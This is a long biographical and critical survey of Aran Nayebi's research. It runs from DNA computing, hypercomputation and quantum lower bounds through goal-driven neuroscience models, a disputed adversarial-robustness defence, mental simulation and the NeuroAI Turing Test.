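# Aran Nayebi: career and research, from theoretical computer science to AI alignment

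## Early mathematics and theoretical computer science, 2009 to 2015

Aran Nayebi is an assistant professor in Carnegie Mellon University's Machine Learning Department, where he leads the NeuroAgents Lab. The lab works between neuroscience and artificial intelligence, and aims to reverse-engineer animal intelligence and build autonomous agents, according to the Foresight Institute's *Aran Nayebi*. The academic genealogy site Neurotree, in *Aran Nayebi, Ph.D*, lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Stanford University (2011 to 2015) and a master's in computer science, also from Stanford (2015 to 2017). He worked as a research assistant to Stephen Baccus in 2015 and 2016, and did his Stanford doctorate in neuroscience under Surya Ganguli and Daniel Yamins from 2016 to 2022. He then became a postdoctoral fellow at MIT's McGovern Institute, advised by Mehrdad Jazayeri and Guangyu Robert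 Yang. His own Stanford University profile, *Aran Nayebi*, gives the subject of his first degree as mathematics and symbolic systems, Stanford's joint programme in computing, logic, language and the mind.

Since 2025 Nayebi has also worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act according to human values and intentions. He told the Future of Life Institute, in *Aran Nayebi*, that he wants to make the prevention of AI catastrophe a "provable science". Some of the theorems he has in mind are lower bounds, which are proofs that no method can solve a problem with less than a stated amount of some resource, such as time or memory. In communication complexity, the resource is the number of bits that parties must exchange to complete a joint task. Nayebi published his first lower bound as an undergraduate. In the middle part of his career he relied on a different tool, the neural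 network, which is a program made of many simple connected units that learns the strengths of its connections from data.

### Matrix multiplication with DNA, and a problem about primes

Nayebi's first listed paper dates from December 2009, nearly two years before he entered Stanford. The publication list *Aran Nayebi*, on the bibliographic site CSAuthors, gives its original title, "Parallel DNA implementation of fast matrix multiplication techniques based on an n-moduli set". The revised version is Nayebi (2009), *Fast matrix multiplication techniques based on the Adleman-Lipton model*. The sole author is almost certainly the same Aran Nayebi, since he cites the paper as his own in a later article written at Stanford.

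The standard method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that if each matrix is divided into four blocks, the product can be computed with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Repeating this within each block reduces the number of operations to the order of n^2.81. Nayebi asked whether DNA could carry out this procedure. In DNA computing, a field that Leonard Adleman opened in 1994, strands store the data, and a chemist computes by mixing, copying, cutting and sorting them in test tubes. Very many strands can react at once, which suits a method that splits into independent parts.

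Ordinary arithmetic interferes with the parallelism because each digit of a sum depends on the carry from the digit before it. Nayebi therefore stored each number as a set of remainders, one for each of several divisors with no common factor. Addition and multiplication act on each remainder separately, without carries. He took this encoding from earlier work on DNA arithmetic and extended it to whole matrices. He also took a running-time estimate from work on electronic machines, in which the leading term is multiplied by 7/8 with every extra level of Strassen's recursion.

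Nayebi acknowledged that the chemistry was the weak point. His scheme needs long chains of joined strands, but the standard reaction produces at most 10 to 15 joins in a row. He proposed a different laboratory technique for the joining step but ran no experiments, and he called the results "primarily theoretical".

A number theory preprint followed in April 2010, also before Stanford. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood had conjectured in 1923 that every large non-square number is the sum of a prime and a square. They also predicted that each number n has roughly √n/log n such sums, times a factor that depends on n. *Upper bounds on the solutions to $n = p+m^2$* (Nayebi, 2010) gives upper bounds on this count rather than a proof of the conjecture. One bound holds for every n up to a limit N, but it grows like N/log N. This is a weak result, because the number being squared cannot exceed √n,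 so simple counting already limits the sums to about √n. The second bound is of order √N and allows a small set of exceptions.

### The case against hypercomputers

At Stanford, Nayebi turned to logic, with guidance from the logician Solomon Feferman. This work led to Nayebi (2012), *Practical intractability*, which he first posted as "Plausible hypercomputability" and published in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2014. In it, he argued against philosophers and computer scientists who held that physical devices might compute things no ordinary computer can.

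A hypercomputer is a machine, real or imagined, that could solve a well-defined problem that no Turing machine can. The Turing machine is Alan Turing's 1936 idealisation of a clerk who follows fixed rules with a pencil and as much paper as needed. The best-known problem it cannot solve is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any given program, whether it will ever stop. One proposal for a hypercomputer is a Turing machine that takes each step in half the time of the previous one, and so completes infinitely many steps in twice the time taken by the first step.

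Critics such as Martin Davis had usually answered these proposals one at a time, arguing that a design either required something infinite, such as a measurement of unlimited precision, or depended on a physical process that nobody could explain how to harness. Nayebi thought both objections were sound, but each ruled out only a single design, and he wanted an argument against any such machine.

Nayebi drew on the work of Robin Gandy, a logician who in 1980 set out four principles for discrete, deterministic machines. Roughly, the machine's present state determines the next one; its parts form a bounded hierarchy; each state can be assembled from small parts in only one way; and each part of the next state depends only on a bounded neighbourhood of the present state. The last principle reflects the physical limits that components have a minimum size and no change can spread faster than light.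 Gandy proved that any device obeying all four principles can compute only what a Turing machine can. The accelerating machine breaks the last principle because its signals would have to travel faster than light.

Jack Copeland and Oron Shagrir had objected that Gandy's principles leave out some conceivable machines, and gave examples. To deal with these examples, Nayebi borrowed a test from the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini. Under this test, a physical process counts as a computation only if a finite observer can use it to get the values of a function. The observer must be able to read the inputs and outputs, define the problem independently of the process, repeat the run, choose the input, build the device, and rely on it. A source of random digits yields a sequence that no Turing machine can produce, but it fails the test because nobody can repeat the run or choose which value comes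 out.

Analogue machines fall outside Gandy's principles, so for them Nayebi used an argument from an unpublished manuscript of Gandy's. It concerns a set of numbers that a program can list but whose membership no program can decide. Gandy held that nobody could design an analogue device that correctly answers membership questions for all numbers below some limit J without knowing how long the program takes to list every member below J. But anyone who knows that can run the program on an ordinary computer for that long and read off the answers.

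The result seems less general than Nayebi wanted. His case against Copeland and Shagrir's examples rests mostly on the requirement that someone could build the device, and he decides whether a device meets it by applying the same two objections he had found too narrow. He also goes through the examples one by one, but for machines that exploit the curved space-time of general relativity, he concludes only that they are unlikely to be buildable. Gandy meant the analogue argument as a challenge to others. The computer scientist Yuri Gurevich had asserted that most real machines do not satisfy Gandy's principles, though Nayebi complained that Gurevich gave hardly any reasons. Nayebi's argument therefore supports only a conditional claim that, given present physics and counting only computations that people could use, none of the proposals he considered works. He conceded much of this, calling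 his constraints preliminary and the whole argument a first step.

Nayebi recommended that the field shift its focus to theories of interaction and timing, and to problems that computers can solve in principle but far too slowly to be useful. Turing's original machine receives its input at the start and then runs alone, so it is a poor model of a web server, or of a medical device that must react to the world on time. He suggested that quantum computers and DNA might help with the slow problems, but admitted that DNA had no current advantage over electronics. He describes this part of the paper as a mixture of survey and speculation.

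### Inverting a permutation with advice

Nayebi's most influential result from these years concerns how much a quantum computer can speed up one such slow problem. *Quantum lower bound for inverting a permutation with advice* (2014), which he wrote with Aleksandrs Belovs, Luca Trevisan and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, answered a question that Trevisan had raised with two earlier co-authors. Nayebi later used Aaronson's theorem on agreement in his alignment work. In 2014 he also posted a preprint on quantum algorithms for finding shortest paths.

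A permutation f rearranges N items. Computing f(x) from x is easy, and the task is to find the x for which f(x) = y when given y. Some cryptographic schemes depend on this being hard. An attacker may have studied f in advance, so the model allows S bits of advice about f, which the attacker computes and stores before seeing y. The attacker may then query f at most T times.

Without advice, a classical computer needs about N queries, while a quantum computer needs about √N using Lov Grover's search algorithm. With advice, a classical computer can do much better using a method that Martin Hellman published in 1980. Suppose f links all the items into one long cycle. The attacker stores S evenly spaced points on the cycle, each with a pointer to the stored point before it. Given y, the attacker applies f repeatedly until reaching a stored point, jumps back to the previous stored point, and applies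 f from there until finding the item that f maps to y. The number of queries, T, is about N/S, so S × T is about N. Andrew Yao proved that no classical method does substantially better.

Could a quantum computer combine the two savings? Nayebi and colleagues proved a limit. Up to logarithmic factors, every quantum algorithm with classical advice must satisfy

T²S ≥ εN.

Here ε is the probability that a randomly drawn f and y form a pair for which the algorithm returns the right x at least two times in three.

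The proof turns a fast inverter into a way of compressing data. There are N! permutations of N items, so any code needs about log₂ N! bits to identify a random one. In the proof, a sender describes a permutation f to a receiver, and both know a random set R, which contains each item with probability proportional to 1/T². The sender transmits the advice, all the values of f outside R, and the set of outputs that f produces on R, but omits which input belongs to which output for certain "good" items in R. The receiver works out the missing pairs by running the inverter on each unmatched output y, answering its queries with the true value of f for items outside R and with y for items inside R.

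Inside R these answers are false except at the x the receiver is looking for. A quantum query can touch many items at once, with some weight on each, and the weights over the whole run add up to at most T. R is so sparse that the total weight on it is typically at most a small constant divided by T. By a standard lemma, false answers shift the final state by at most the square root of the product of T and the weight on the altered items, which here is a small constant. The inverter therefore still produces x more often than not, and the receiver can find x by simulating the run. Against classical queries, a denser set that includes each item with probability about 1/T would suffice, which is why the quantum bound has an extra factor of T.

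With good probability there are at least about εN/T² good items, and leaving their pairing out of the description saves at least about that many bits. The only significant addition is the S bits of advice. Since the description cannot be much shorter than log₂ N! bits, S must be at least about εN/T², which is the bound.

If N = 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion items), S = 2²⁰ and ε is constant, then T² must be at least about 2²⁰, so the theorem rules out fewer than roughly 2¹⁰, or a thousand, queries. Hellman's method and Grover's search both need about 2²⁰, or a million, queries, though Grover's search uses no advice. The theorem does not determine whether a number of queries between a thousand and a million would be enough.

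Nayebi and colleagues suspected that the true answer was at the upper end. The only useful advice seemed to be points along the cycle, as in Hellman's method, and earlier work had shown that quantum computers cannot speed up repeated application of a function. They found the same gap in a simpler puzzle of Yao's, in which a player with m bits of notes must name the bit in one of N boxes by opening only other boxes. A classical player must open about N/m boxes. They proved that a quantum player must open at least about √(N/m), but found no strategy that came close to that bound.

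### What later papers did about the gap

The 2014 proof also did not cover advice in the form of a quantum state, because the receiver has to use the advice once for every missing pair and an unknown quantum state cannot be copied. In *Lower Bounds for Function Inversion with Quantum Advice*, Chung, Liao and Qian (2019) credit Hhan, Xagawa and Yamakawa with extending the bound to quantum advice for permutations. Chung, Liao and Qian extended it to random functions, in which several inputs may share an output. The bound was still on T²S, and they knew of no method better than Grover's or Hellman's.

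A year later, Chung, Guo and colleagues (2020) proved a stronger bound in *Tight Quantum Time-Space Tradeoffs for Function Inversion*. Inverting a random function with constant probability requires ST + T² to be at least about N, even with quantum advice. If N = 2⁴⁰ and S = 2²⁰, T must be at least about 2²⁰, so advice of that size gives no substantial improvement on Grover's search for random functions.

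For classical advice, Chung and colleagues replace the algorithm with a player who has none. The player guesses the S bits of advice, correctly with probability 2⁻ˢ, and uses the guess to invert about S random outputs. If all the outputs arrived together, the player could use Grover's search to look for any of them at once, and the argument would give only the old T²S bound. The player therefore receives them one at a time, so early queries cannot target later outputs. The same technique settled Yao's puzzle for classical advice, showing that quantum queries give essentially no advantage, as Nayebi and his co-authors had suspected.

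The 2020 paper left the question open for permutations, the case covered by the 2014 theorem. A bound of the same form would completely close the gap for permutations, because Hellman's method and Grover's search together already match it up to logarithmic factors.

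## Neuroscience at Stanford, 2015 to 2022

### From logic to the retina

Nayebi was interested in the mind long before he had a way to study it. He told the podcast host Paul Middlebrooks (2025) how he changed fields, in *Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test*. As an undergraduate among logicians, he heard Peter Koellner, a set theorist at Harvard, remark that there were many theories of how the mind and brain should work, but that nobody could settle them without experiments. Bill Newsome, a neuroscientist at Stanford, then told him that neuroscience needed more people with mathematical backgrounds and pointed him to a textbook of theoretical neuroscience. Nayebi specialised in AI for his master's degree because he expected machine learning to be more useful in neuroscience than number theory and logic.

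He had done no biology, so he joined the laboratory of Stephen Baccus, who studies the retina. Two of Baccus's students, Lane McIntosh and Niru Maheswaranathan, had started modeling the retina with a convolutional neural network for a deep learning course project. This kind of network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, passes the results through a simple nonlinear step, and repeats this over several layers. The retina also has layers of cells, and each cell responds to a small patch of the scene. Older mathematical methods worked well for artificial stimuli such as random flicker, but their guarantees don't hold for natural scenes, which vary in too many ways.

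The team trained its network to reproduce recordings from ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output to the brain, and published the work in 2016. In his doctoral thesis, *A Goal-Driven Approach to Systems Neuroscience*, Nayebi (2022) counts the network among the first multi-layer models of how the retina responds to natural scenes. He adds that units inside such networks responded like the retina's intermediate cells, although nobody had fitted them to those cells.

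Baccus taught him to ask which part of a model corresponds to which part of the biology. Nayebi gave Middlebrooks an example of what Baccus warned against: a researcher fits a large, fashionable network to retinal recordings, shows that it predicts new responses well, and never checks whether anything inside it resembles the retina's cells.

### A disputed defence against adversarial inputs

By 2017 convolutional networks were also the leading models of the brain's visual system, but they had a weakness that human vision does not seem to share. An attacker can alter an image's pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network will assign the image to a completely different category. Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) warned that attackers could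 fool working systems without knowing how they were built. They also took the weakness as a sign that the models lacked something the brain has. The paper is Nayebi's first on the reliability of AI systems.

A common explanation for the weakness is that artificial units add up many inputs. If an attacker changes every pixel's value by a small amount ε in whichever direction helps the attack, the total input to a unit with weights wᵢ changes by ε times the sum of |wᵢ|. With hundreds of pixels, this change can be large. In biological neurons, the branches that receive inputs contain switch-like channels, so only tens to hundreds of inputs can add up linearly before a channel switches.

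Nayebi and Ganguli added a penalty during training instead of modelling these branches. The penalty pushed each artificial unit towards the flat parts of its response curve, where a small change in input hardly affects the output. They tested these "saturated" networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One attack calculated the gradient, which is how the network's error changes with each pixel, and shifted every pixel by a quarter of its full range in the direction that increased the error. It reduced an ordinary convolutional network's accuracy from 99.35% to 5.62%. Under the same attack, a network trained on adversarial examples scored 83.83%, and the saturated network, which was not trained on any, scored 98.45%. Attacks that refined the altered image step by step also mostly failed, some even after 30 million steps.

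Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, attributed the apparent robustness to numerical rounding. They reproduced the effect in their own saturated networks, one of which kept 96.6% accuracy under the standard attack. But the response curves were so flat that for 97.9% of the images the computer rounded the entire gradient to zero, so the attack had no direction to follow and left those images unchanged. Brendel and Bethge then made the curves slightly less steep while calculating the gradient, which kept it from rounding to zero. On the resulting images, the original saturated network's accuracy dropped to 1.7%.

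Brendel and Bethge could not be certain that the same attack would defeat the 2017 networks, because they did not have the code and did not test a convolutional network. Nayebi and Ganguli had noticed that the image kept changing during their longest attack, so the gradient there was not exactly zero. This does not help their case much, because in the networks Brendel and Bethge trained, the few gradient values that survived were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than normal and may have been rounding errors. *And/or trade-off in artificial neurons* (2021) also attributes the good results to vanishing gradients, though it still argues for the idea of saturation. The defence probably disabled the attack without making the networks much harder to fool.

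### Goal-driven modelling

Nayebi first heard of Daniel Yamins's work at a meeting of Baccus's laboratory. In 2014 Yamins and colleagues had shown that a network trained to recognise objects could predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, even though it had not been trained on neural recordings. In his doctorate, Nayebi extended this method, called goal-driven modelling, to other brain areas and species.

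This method differs from the one he had used on the retina, where the network learned directly from neural recordings. In his thesis, Nayebi gives two reasons for abandoning direct fitting in areas further from the eye. Modeling these areas requires deeper networks with many more parameters, which tend to fit the recorded examples too closely and fail on new images. Even a successful fit would only replace one neural circuit with another, without showing why the original circuit responds as it does.

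A goal-driven model begins instead with a guess about what the brain area is for. To model the areas that recognise objects, the researcher makes four choices:

- The data stream is what the network receives, for example photographs of everyday objects.
- The objective function is a formula that scores its performance. For naming objects, it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct category. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3.
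- The architecture is the arrangement of units and connections.
- The learning rule determines how the connections change. It is normally backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts it to reduce the error.

After training, the researcher shows the network the same images that an animal saw while electrodes recorded its neurons. For each neuron, a linear regression finds the weighted sum of the network's units that best matches the neuron's responses to some of the images. The researcher then checks how well that weighted sum predicts the neuron's responses to the remaining images. Even a perfect model should not be expected to score 100%, because two animals of the same species differ. Nayebi therefore uses the same kind of regression to measure how well one animal's neurons predict another's, and takes the result as the standard for models.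 He and others later developed the comparison into a general test in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025).

In his thesis, dated March 2022, Nayebi combines the data stream and the objective into a single "task". He claims that a task, an architecture and a learning rule together make up an interpretable hypothesis about how evolution shaped a brain area. A combination that predicts the recordings better than its rivals is the better hypothesis. He thinks animals are unlikely to learn from category labels, and he treats both the labelled objective and backpropagation as stand-ins for something more biological.

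### Recurrent networks and primate vision

The networks Yamins used were feedforward, meaning signals passed through them once, from the first layer to the last. The visual cortex also has many recurrent connections, which run within an area or back to an earlier one, and the activity of its neurons keeps changing for 100 to 200 milliseconds after an image appears. In *Task-Driven Convolutional Recurrent Models of the Visual System* (2018), Nayebi, Bear and colleagues asked whether recurrence helps to recognise objects and whether it explains these changes in activity.

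They added recurrent connections to convolutional networks and trained them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A signal took 10 milliseconds to cross each connection, about as long as it takes between areas of the cortex. Recurrence adds parameters, which could improve accuracy by themselves, so the team compared each network with a copy that had the same parameters but ran for only the minimum number of steps. Standard recurrent units gained almost nothing from running longer. A new unit did much better. It let the incoming signal pass straight through at the first step, then used its stored activity to control how much of the later input to keep.

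An automated search then tried about 7,000 variations on this design. More than 80% of the first, random batch learned nothing or became unstable, but later variations improved steadily. The team fully trained one network from the middle of the range, and it classified 72.9% of test images correctly. ResNet-34, a feedforward network with nearly twice as many layers, scored 73.1%. The recurrent network had 15.5 million parameters, compared with 21.8 million for ResNet-34.

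The comparison with the brain used recordings from macaque V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT), two later stages of the pathway that recognises objects. The recurrent network matched the neurons' activity over time, using the same regression at every moment. However, averaged over all images, the recurrent network was clearly better than the feedforward network only after the image had disappeared and the feedforward network had stopped responding, so the early response looked largely feedforward.

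The follow-up paper, *Recurrent Connections in the Primate Ventral Visual Stream* (Nayebi, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2022), added a stricter test, which the thesis describes in detail. For each image, the team found when a simple decoder could identify the object from IT activity as accurately as the monkeys did. They found the corresponding moment for each network and correlated the two sets of times across up to 1,320 images. Earlier studies had automatically given feedforward networks a score of zero for timing. Nayebi and his co-authors tested these networks more fairly by treating successive layers as successive moments.

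The best recurrent network, which used a standard recurrent unit, had a correlation of 0.237, and the best feedforward network, with 152 layers, had one of 0.173. The difference is statistically reliable, but both correlations are weak. The circuit found by the automated search recognised objects more accurately with fewer parameters, but its correlation was only about 0.195.

Nayebi and colleagues concluded that recurrence lets the brain fit a powerful network into a limited space by reusing the same neurons over time. Their results show that this would work, and that networks built this way match the recordings somewhat better. The results are weaker evidence that the connections evolved to save space. The early response may also be less simple than it appeared in 2018. *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* (2026) presents evidence that this pathway encodes images dynamically.

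Another experiment supports the choice of method. When the team trained the recurrent connections directly on neural recordings, the network predicted activity for new images and new neurons but lost its ability to recognise objects, which the model was supposed to explain.

Nayebi found that the most accurate model of the mouse visual cortex was a shallow network that learned from low-resolution images without category labels.

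### Learning without matching weights

All these networks learned by backpropagation, which is hard to reconcile with biology. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W. To pass the error back to the previous layer, backpropagation multiplies it by the transpose of W, the same table with its rows and columns exchanged. In a brain, a separate set of connections would presumably have to carry the error backwards, and their weights would have to keep matching the forward weights exactly as those changed.

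Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues had found that a network could learn to read handwritten digits even if the backward weights were random and fixed. Nayebi told Middlebrooks that Lillicrap had run this as a control and expected it to fail. In a 2016 talk, Lillicrap reported that the method fell further behind backpropagation as tasks became harder and failed on ImageNet. The ImageNet failure mattered for goal-driven modelling because networks trained on ImageNet predicted neural activity well, while networks trained on digits did not.

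Kunin, Nayebi and colleagues (2020), in *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry*, let the backward weights learn too. They assembled simple terms that could guide this learning, such as one that keeps the weights small to save energy, and searched for combinations that worked on ImageNet with an 18-layer network. They then tested those combinations on other architectures. This test matters because evolution would have to repeat the search for every new kind of brain if a rule needed retuning for every network, which makes such a rule a poor candidate for biology.

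Their best local rule, which used only information available within each layer, needed less retuning than an earlier one. It still did worse than backpropagation, and the gap grew in deeper networks. Two other rules consistently matched backpropagation. One of them, Symmetric Alignment, gradually pulls the backward weights towards the forward ones, and it tolerated noise better than backpropagation did. But these two rules are not local, because the backward connections need an estimate of the forward weights. Backpropagation needs a perfect, instant copy of those weights, while these rules need only an approximate one. The study left open how a brain would obtain it.

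*Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020) aims to help experimenters find out which learning rule a brain uses. It shows that in artificial networks, the changing activity of the units is enough to tell learning rules apart. This is encouraging because activity is much easier to record than the strength of synapses. When Nayebi discussed the result in 2025, nobody had yet confirmed it in animals. He said then that learning rules were no longer a main focus of the field or of his own work, though *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (2026) cites the 2020 study and continues the search for alternatives.

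### The cells that fit no category

The medial entorhinal cortex helps animals navigate and remember. Neuroscientists know it best for grid cells, which each fire at regularly spaced points as the animal moves, and border cells, which fire near walls. Most cells there fit neither description. In a 2021 study that became a chapter of his thesis, Nayebi and his co-authors asked whether these "heterogeneous" cells do anything useful.

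The team first checked whether the heterogeneous cells were simply noisy, and found that in rodent recordings they responded as consistently as grid cells. The team then trained recurrent networks to track an animal's position from its movements along simulated paths. The networks' output was the activity of simulated place cells, each of which is active in one part of the space. The training did not specify grid cells or any other cell type. The best of the networks explained nearly all the variation across the whole recorded population that a model could be expected to explain, and did better than models built around grid cells alone.

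The team also ran an experiment that would be difficult in an animal, switching off different groups of units in the network and measuring how much worse it became at tracking position. Removing heterogeneous units impaired tracking about as much as removing grid and border units. Another version of the model, whose position tracking was biased towards rewards, reproduced the way real cells change their firing when a reward is present.

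Nayebi concluded that the area contains a continuum of cells in one network, with grid and border cells as its most recognisable members. The consistent recordings and accurate predictions support this view. The evidence that heterogeneous cells matter for navigation is more indirect, because the team removed units from a model rather than cells from an animal. The researchers also chose place cells as the model's output, which affects how well the model matches the brain.

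### Does prediction amount to explanation?

The main objection to goal-driven modelling is that a network can predict neural activity without explaining it. A trained network has millions of weights that nobody can interpret individually, so a scientist may end up with two systems to understand instead of one. The regression can also find a combination of units that predicts neural activity even if the network produces its own activity by a different process from the brain's. This objection is similar to Baccus's warning about the retina and to Nayebi's own complaint that direct fitting merely replaces one circuit with another.

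Nayebi answered the objection in a section of his thesis titled "What constitutes understanding?" In his view, the explanation lies in the choices that produced the network (its inputs, objective, architecture and learning rule) rather than in its weights. Each choice can be summarised in a few words, and together they describe why the brain area responds as it does. Researchers can also examine every unit in a good model, and have used such models to design images that drive chosen neurons more strongly than traditional stimuli could.

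The dispute continued in April 2025, when Middlebrooks presented Nayebi with the view of James DiCarlo, a neuroscientist at MIT, that being able to build a system and predict its behaviour basically is understanding. Middlebrooks suggested that people need short, simple statements before they can say they understand something, and asked whether the new models meant giving that up. Nayebi replied that neuroscientists explain a brain area to each other by naming the task, architecture and learning rule that predict its activity, not by reciting a network's weights. He largely agreed with DiCarlo about prediction, especially for poorly understood areas, where the first model that predicts anything is a large advance and finer questions can come later.

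Middlebrooks also asked why a model's internal workings should match the brain's if different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Nayebi answered that a demanding task leaves few workable solutions, so AI systems and brains tend to arrive at similar ones. He pointed out that better AI methods had repeatedly produced better models of the brain, even when the methods' inventors had no interest in neuroscience.

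This reply is strongest where changing one of the choices clearly changes the predictions, as with the mouse, where depth, image resolution and objective all made a difference. It is weaker where different choices do equally well. In the same interview, Nayebi said that vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, match the brain about as well as convolutional networks do, and he suggested that they learn to approximate convolution. In that case, prediction alone cannot show which architecture is closer to the brain's. Nayebi also describes backpropagation as a stand-in, so a model's success is weak evidence of how the animal learned. The method can offer an account of the demands that shaped a brain area, but explaining how the area's cells meet those demands requires a separate account. Nayebi accepts that the approach has limits, and when Middlebrooks asked how likely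 it was that the field was working in the wrong paradigm, he said "probably 10%".

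## MIT and the laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, 2022 to 2026

### Mental simulation

Most of the networks in Nayebi's doctoral work modelled how an animal perceives its present surroundings. At MIT's McGovern Institute, he turned to how animals predict what will happen next. A long-standing theory holds that the brain does this by simulating the scene, as when a person catches a ball that has passed briefly behind a tree. Nayebi studied the question with his advisers, Mehrdad Jazayeri and Guangyu Robert Yang, with support from MIT's K. Lisa Yang Integrative Computational Neuroscience (ICoN) Center.

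In *Neural Foundations of Mental Simulation* (2023), Nayebi, Rajalingham and colleagues compared 41 networks that differed mainly in what they predicted. Some predicted every pixel of the next video frame. Others divided the scene into ten object "slots" and predicted how the slots would change. The rest combined an encoder, which other researchers had already trained on large collections of images or video, with a small recurrent network. The encoder turned each frame into a compact set of features, and the recurrent network learned to predict the next set. The networks learned to predict mainly from Physion, a collection of simulated scenes in which objects roll, collide, fall or drape over one another.

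The team first compared the networks with people at predicting, from the start of a simulated scene, whether a red object would touch a yellow one. People were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best pixel predictors came closest to people, at 61 to 63%, and made the most human-like errors. The object-slot networks did worst.

The comparison with monkeys used a video game called Mental-Pong, which was not part of any network's training. The monkey moves a paddle to intercept a ball that starts from one of 79 positions and disappears for about 0.9 seconds before it arrives. The recordings covered 1,889 units (roughly, neurons) in the dorsomedial frontal cortex of two monkeys. Each network received the visible part of the ball's path as input, then ran without further input. A linear regression matched the network's units to the neurons, as in Nayebi's earlier work on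 vision. The scores are correlations between predicted and recorded activity, given as percentages.

| Basis of the prediction | Match to the monkeys' neurons |
|---|---|
| Every pixel of the next frame | 14 to 25% |
| Object slots | 14 to 23% |
| Features from encoders trained on still images | at most 30% |
| Features from VIP, a video encoder | 7 to 18% |
| Features from R3M or VC-1, two other video encoders | 46 to 49% |
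| The ball's true position | 51% |
| The ball's true position and velocity | 61% |

For the last two rows, the team ran the regression on the ball's real path instead of a network. The best networks did nearly as well as the true position, without being trained on the game. The pixel predictors did badly, and one of them, FitVid, predicted that the ball would stand still. Across all the networks, accuracy on the human task was not reliably related to how well a network tracked the hidden ball.

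Only the networks that used VC-1, an encoder trained on first-person video for robotics, matched both people and monkeys reasonably well, though the pixel predictors matched people better. Nayebi and colleagues concluded that the brain probably predicts the future using a compact description of the scene, which it can reuse for other tasks, rather than fine visual detail.

The controls partly support this. Without the recurrent network, the features from VC-1 and R3M reached only 19% and 25%, so the prediction step matters. R3M and VIP have the same architecture and learned from the same first-person videos with different objectives, but R3M matched the neurons far better. It is less clear why the image encoders failed. Nayebi and his co-authors suggested that networks trained on still pictures may be unable to follow a single object through time. But VC-1 also learned from single frames,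 taken from video, so its advantage may come from the content of first-person video rather than from learning about movement.

### An agent in five parts

Nayebi moved to Carnegie Mellon between late 2023, when he still gave MIT as his address, and February 2025. According to the university, his post is in both the Neuroscience Institute and the Machine Learning Department. *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (Keller, Tornell and colleagues, 2025), which he co-supervised, also lists the Robotics Institute among his affiliations and acknowledges a grant to him from the Burroughs Wellcome Fund, a private foundation for biomedical research.

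In his interview with Middlebrooks, Nayebi explained that he wanted the new laboratory to build a complete agent, meaning a system that turns what it senses into actions. He divided the agent into five modules:

- The sensory module turns vision and other senses into features.
- The world model predicts how the agent's surroundings will change. It needs only the intuitive physics that people and animals use, which can be wrong in detail. Nayebi considers this the hardest module to build.
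- The planning module uses these predictions to choose a course of action, starting with the broad outline. Someone walking to a building across town plans by landmarks and not by individual steps.
- The motor module turns the plan into movements.
- The intrinsic goals determine which plans the agent prefers when nobody gives it a reward. Hunger and pain are examples from animals, and an agent might also learn to seek out new information.

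The best networks in the 2023 study in effect combined a sensory module with a world model. Nayebi is not committed to these five modules and expects the divisions in a real brain to be approximate. He left out language because animals can model the world without it.

Researchers in NeuroAI have usually compared one network with one brain area. Nayebi wants to use recordings from whole brains because complex behaviour depends on how areas interact, and researchers cannot test explanations of those interactions with a model of a single area. He also hopes that comparing several species will show which modules they share. An agent that keeps learning as it explores could also help researchers begin to separate the effects of evolution from those of an animal's own experience. Researchers usually train a network once and then freeze it, so the training stands in for both.

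Middlebrooks pointed out that builders of earlier systems of this kind had found the individual modules fairly easy and the connections between them hard. Nayebi agreed that the connections were hard, but thought the modules were also still unsolved for an agent that must handle unfamiliar, unstructured surroundings. Middlebrooks asked how he could divide an agent into modules while believing that the brain spreads its functions widely. Nayebi replied that his modules have very general jobs, such as predicting the next state of the world, and that more specialised responses, for instance to faces, can develop inside them during training.

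Robots are a long-term aim, but the laboratory works in simulation first. A simulated body can have many more independently moving joints than current robots, which makes it closer to an animal's. Many neuroscientists also run experiments in virtual reality, so the laboratory can show a simulated animal exactly what the real one saw.

### The NeuroAI Turing Test

A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if people cannot tell its responses from a human's. In February 2025 Jenelle Feather, Meenakshi Khosla, N. Apurva Ratan Murty and Nayebi argued in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that matching behaviour is not enough for a model of the brain, because very different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. Their version compares both behaviour and representations, by which they mean the activity of populations of neurons or artificial units. On each, a model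 should match a brain as well as brains match one another, a standard Nayebi had applied to neurons in his doctoral work.

To run the test, a researcher chooses a measure of difference and applies it to every pair of animals, then to the model paired with each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of scores and the model's scores are not systematically larger.

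The choice of standard can change a model's score considerably. A neuron responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same image, and researchers had long corrected for this with a "noise ceiling", the best score that such variable responses allow. The noise ceiling does not account for differences between brains. Nayebi gave Middlebrooks the example of HvM, a widely used set of recordings from macaques looking at objects. Vision models explained only 50 to 60% of the responses when measured against the noise ceiling, which suggested that they needed major improvements. The same models scored about 90% against the animal-to-animal standard.

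Suppose a model scores 55 on a scale where the noise ceiling is 100, and a second monkey's neurons score 61. The model has then reached 55/61, or about 90%, of the second monkey's score. Nayebi thought researchers should stop trying to improve their scores on HvM and collect recordings with more varied images, though he did not conclude that object recognition was solved.

Models also reach nearly 90% of the animal-to-animal standard in the mouse visual cortex, but the best networks from Nayebi's 2023 study fall far short of it in the monkeys' frontal cortex.

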